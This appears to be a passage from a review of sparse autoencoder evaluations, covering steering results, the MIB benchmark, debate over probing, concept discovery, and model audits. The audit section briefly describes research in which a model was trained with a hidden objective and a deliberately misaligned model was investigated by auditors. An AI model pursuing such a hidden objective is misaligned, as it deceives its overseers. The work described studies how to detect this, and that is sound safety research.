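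| Latents used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Selection by change in confidence at least doubled the steering score on every model and helped all five designs, BatchTopK most consistently. The paper reports an average gain of 52.5% over the output score, but the scores in its table give gains of 41%, 37% and 13%. The researchers also tried several subsets of latents for each SAE and kept the best, so the gains would probably be smaller on new concepts. As in the Stack Exchange study, selection discards the concepts on which steering fails.

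Wang and colleagues found no correlation between an SAE's autointerp score and its percentage gain from selection (−0.07, with a confidence interval that includes zero). They conclude that interpretability is irrelevant to the best steering latents and might even be harmful. The measurement doesn't show that, because an SAE that steers well before selection has less room for a large percentage gain. The gain could therefore be unrelated to interpretability even if the final steering score is related to it.

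Anyone who wants to steer a model with an existing SAE should therefore work on choosing latents before training a new design. An autointerp score is only a weak guide to which SAE to use.

### Locating variables on MIB

Steering tests whether a latent can push a model towards a topic. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tests whether SAEs can locate the variables a model uses in a calculation. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one. If some components of its activation hold the carried digit, replacing them with their values from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is how often such swaps have exactly the predicted effect.

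The researchers trained on-off switches, as in SAEBench's RAVEL test, to select among SAE latents and, separately, among the activation's raw coordinates. They also tested distributed alignment search (DAS), a supervised method that learns new directions for each variable, and a crude swap of the whole activation. These are some of the scores, averaged over layers.

| Variable | Model | DAS | Raw coordinates | SAE latents | Whole activation |
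|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the correct answer, simple questions | Gemma 2 | 77% | 63% | 51% | 44% |
| Position of the correct answer, science questions | Gemma 2 | 76% | 63% | 54% | 43% |
| Language of a city | Gemma 2 | 62% | 54% | 53% | 45% |
| Country of a city | Gemma 2 | 57% | 53% | 49% | 49% |
| Carried digit in addition | Llama 3.1 | 54% | 47% | 38% | 35% |

DAS learned its directions from examples of the variable, so its results show what is possible but aren't a fair comparison for the SAEs. The raw coordinates are a fairer comparison because they had the same training as the SAE latents but used no dictionary. They generally did as well as the latents or better. When the variable was a city's country, SAE latents did no better than swapping everything.

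The SAEs came from two public collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, with one design for each model. A Matryoshka SAE might do better, since latents with fewer gaps should be easier to swap, but *MIB* did not test this. The addition results are also weak evidence about SAEs, because every method did poorly on that task and the models may not carry digits in this way.

The results of a competition on the same benchmark later in 2025 favored approaches other than sparse dictionaries. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that the substantial improvements in locating variables came from methods that used nonlinear functions during training. In October 2026, Noroozi and colleagues still described supervised methods as ahead of SAEs on steering, concept detection and locating variables, and said they had not tried to close that gap.

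### Is probing the right test?

Sam Marks, who worked on an Anthropic auditing study described below, objected to DeepMind's interpretation in the comments on its results. Marks argues that even a perfect SAE, with a clear latent for everything in the activation, might not produce probes that generalise better than a linear probe. The experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, and they might not, however good the SAE is. On this view, losing to linear probes is evidence about how useful interpretability is for that task, not about how good SAEs are.

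A DeepMind researcher replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, so a method that does worse at it has a weakness. The researcher would have accepted a result slightly below the linear probe's, but took the size of the gap as a sign that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

Marks is right that losing to a linear probe doesn't prove an SAE is bad. Probing may still be a reasonable way to compare SAEs, even if it is a poor reason to use an SAE in the first place. In Chanin's tests on artificial data, one-latent probing scores agreed fairly well with how accurately SAEs had recovered the planted features.

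The objection is also weaker against the other benchmarks. If an autoencoder's dictionary captured the model's real components, it should make it easier to swap the variable for a city's country, but it did not do so on *MIB*.

Marks sees more promise in cases where nobody has data that isolates the problem. For example, one classifier in SAEBench's SCR test was trained only on male professors and female nurses. Someone could read the latents and remove those about gender without needing gender labels. But Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the text also works well on this task, so the example was easier than it first appeared. Another commenter doubted that such cases would be common, since people could put the effort spent on interpretability into collecting better data.

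### Discovering unknown concepts

In the position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that the negative results concern tasks such as probing and steering, where the researcher supplies a concept and the method has to act on it. They argue that SAEs are especially useful for discovery, where the method has to produce the concepts. For example, an auditor might look for unexpected properties that bias a model's decisions, or a health researcher might look for properties of patient records that predict an outcome.

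The distinction is sound because a linear probe needs labels, so it can't suggest a concept that nobody has thought of. In DeepMind's own project, for example, Smith and colleagues compared harmful prompts with harmless ones and found that one of the most predictive SAE latents responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. They corrected this and other formatting differences before the main test. The linear probe outperformed the SAE in that test, but the SAE had helped improve the probe.

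Negative results also extend beyond known concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault in a dataset of human and AI-written text, where a predictive latent fired mostly on full stops and the AI-written texts more often ended with one. They then ran an ordinary logistic regression classifier over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that the tokens it responded to most were also mostly punctuation, so the simpler method could have revealed the same problem.

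It is easier to find something with a second method after the first has shown what to look for, so this comparison probably favours the baseline. A fair test would give the two methods to different people who don't know the answer.

### Cases where SAEs did better

Kantamneni and colleagues found one case where an SAE latent beat a strong baseline. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a latent that fired on bad grammar often differed from the labels, and the labels looked wrong. Three language models classified 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. On those sentences, the single latent matched the vote considerably more often than logistic regression did.

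This makes sense because the SAE's training never used the labels, whereas logistic regression learned any systematic mistakes in them. Randomly flipped labels, as in the study's noise test, have no pattern to learn, which may be why SAEs had no advantage there. The 25% figure is probably too high, since an earlier check by human speakers found 13% disagreement. Logistic regression could also be used to find mislabelled sentences, so the SAE's advantage was only in classifying them correctly.

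In another success, a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues used SAEs to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a compact notation for searching text. Wu and colleagues cite the study as a case where SAEs gave the best available trade-off between controlling the model and preserving its abilities. Labelled data was scarce, which should favour SAEs. Smith and colleagues consider the setting somewhat contrived, because "this is a regular expression" is a simple concept that an SAE is likely to learn.

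These cases show that SAEs can be useful, but neither involved a comparison of several designs, so they don't show which kind to use.

### Model audits

An audit is a more realistic test of discovery, because the investigators don't know what they will find. In Anthropic's auditing study, researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective. Four teams who weren't told the objective then investigated the model using SAEs, analysis of the training data and other techniques.

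This was a real investigation that used SAEs, but other tools could do much of the same work. Marks reports that semantic search, which finds training documents by meaning, was a good baseline. He takes this mainly as evidence that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than he had thought. Semantic search requires access to that data, which an outside auditor may not have, whereas an SAE requires only the model's activations.

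Anthropic (2026) introduced another alternative to SAEs, natural language autoencoders, in which one language model describes an activation in words and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Anthropic used them in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports a test in which AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents with natural language autoencoders outperformed the baselines and could succeed even without the misaligned model's training data.

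None of SAEBench's eight tests measures whether an SAE helps anyone find something unexpected. Its rankings may still be relevant to audits, since a latent that misses some examples of its concept could hide a problem, and a misleading description could waste an auditor's time. But auditing might require quite different qualities from probing. An auditor can check a suspicious latent by other means, so a few bad latents do little harm, but a missing one could be serious.

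Smith and colleagues suggest that if SAEs are mainly a tool for exploration, researchers could accept somewhat lower quality in exchange for using much less compute to train them. A design that needs a tenth of the compute could then be more useful than one that gains a point of explained variance, even though it would rank lower on the usual plots.
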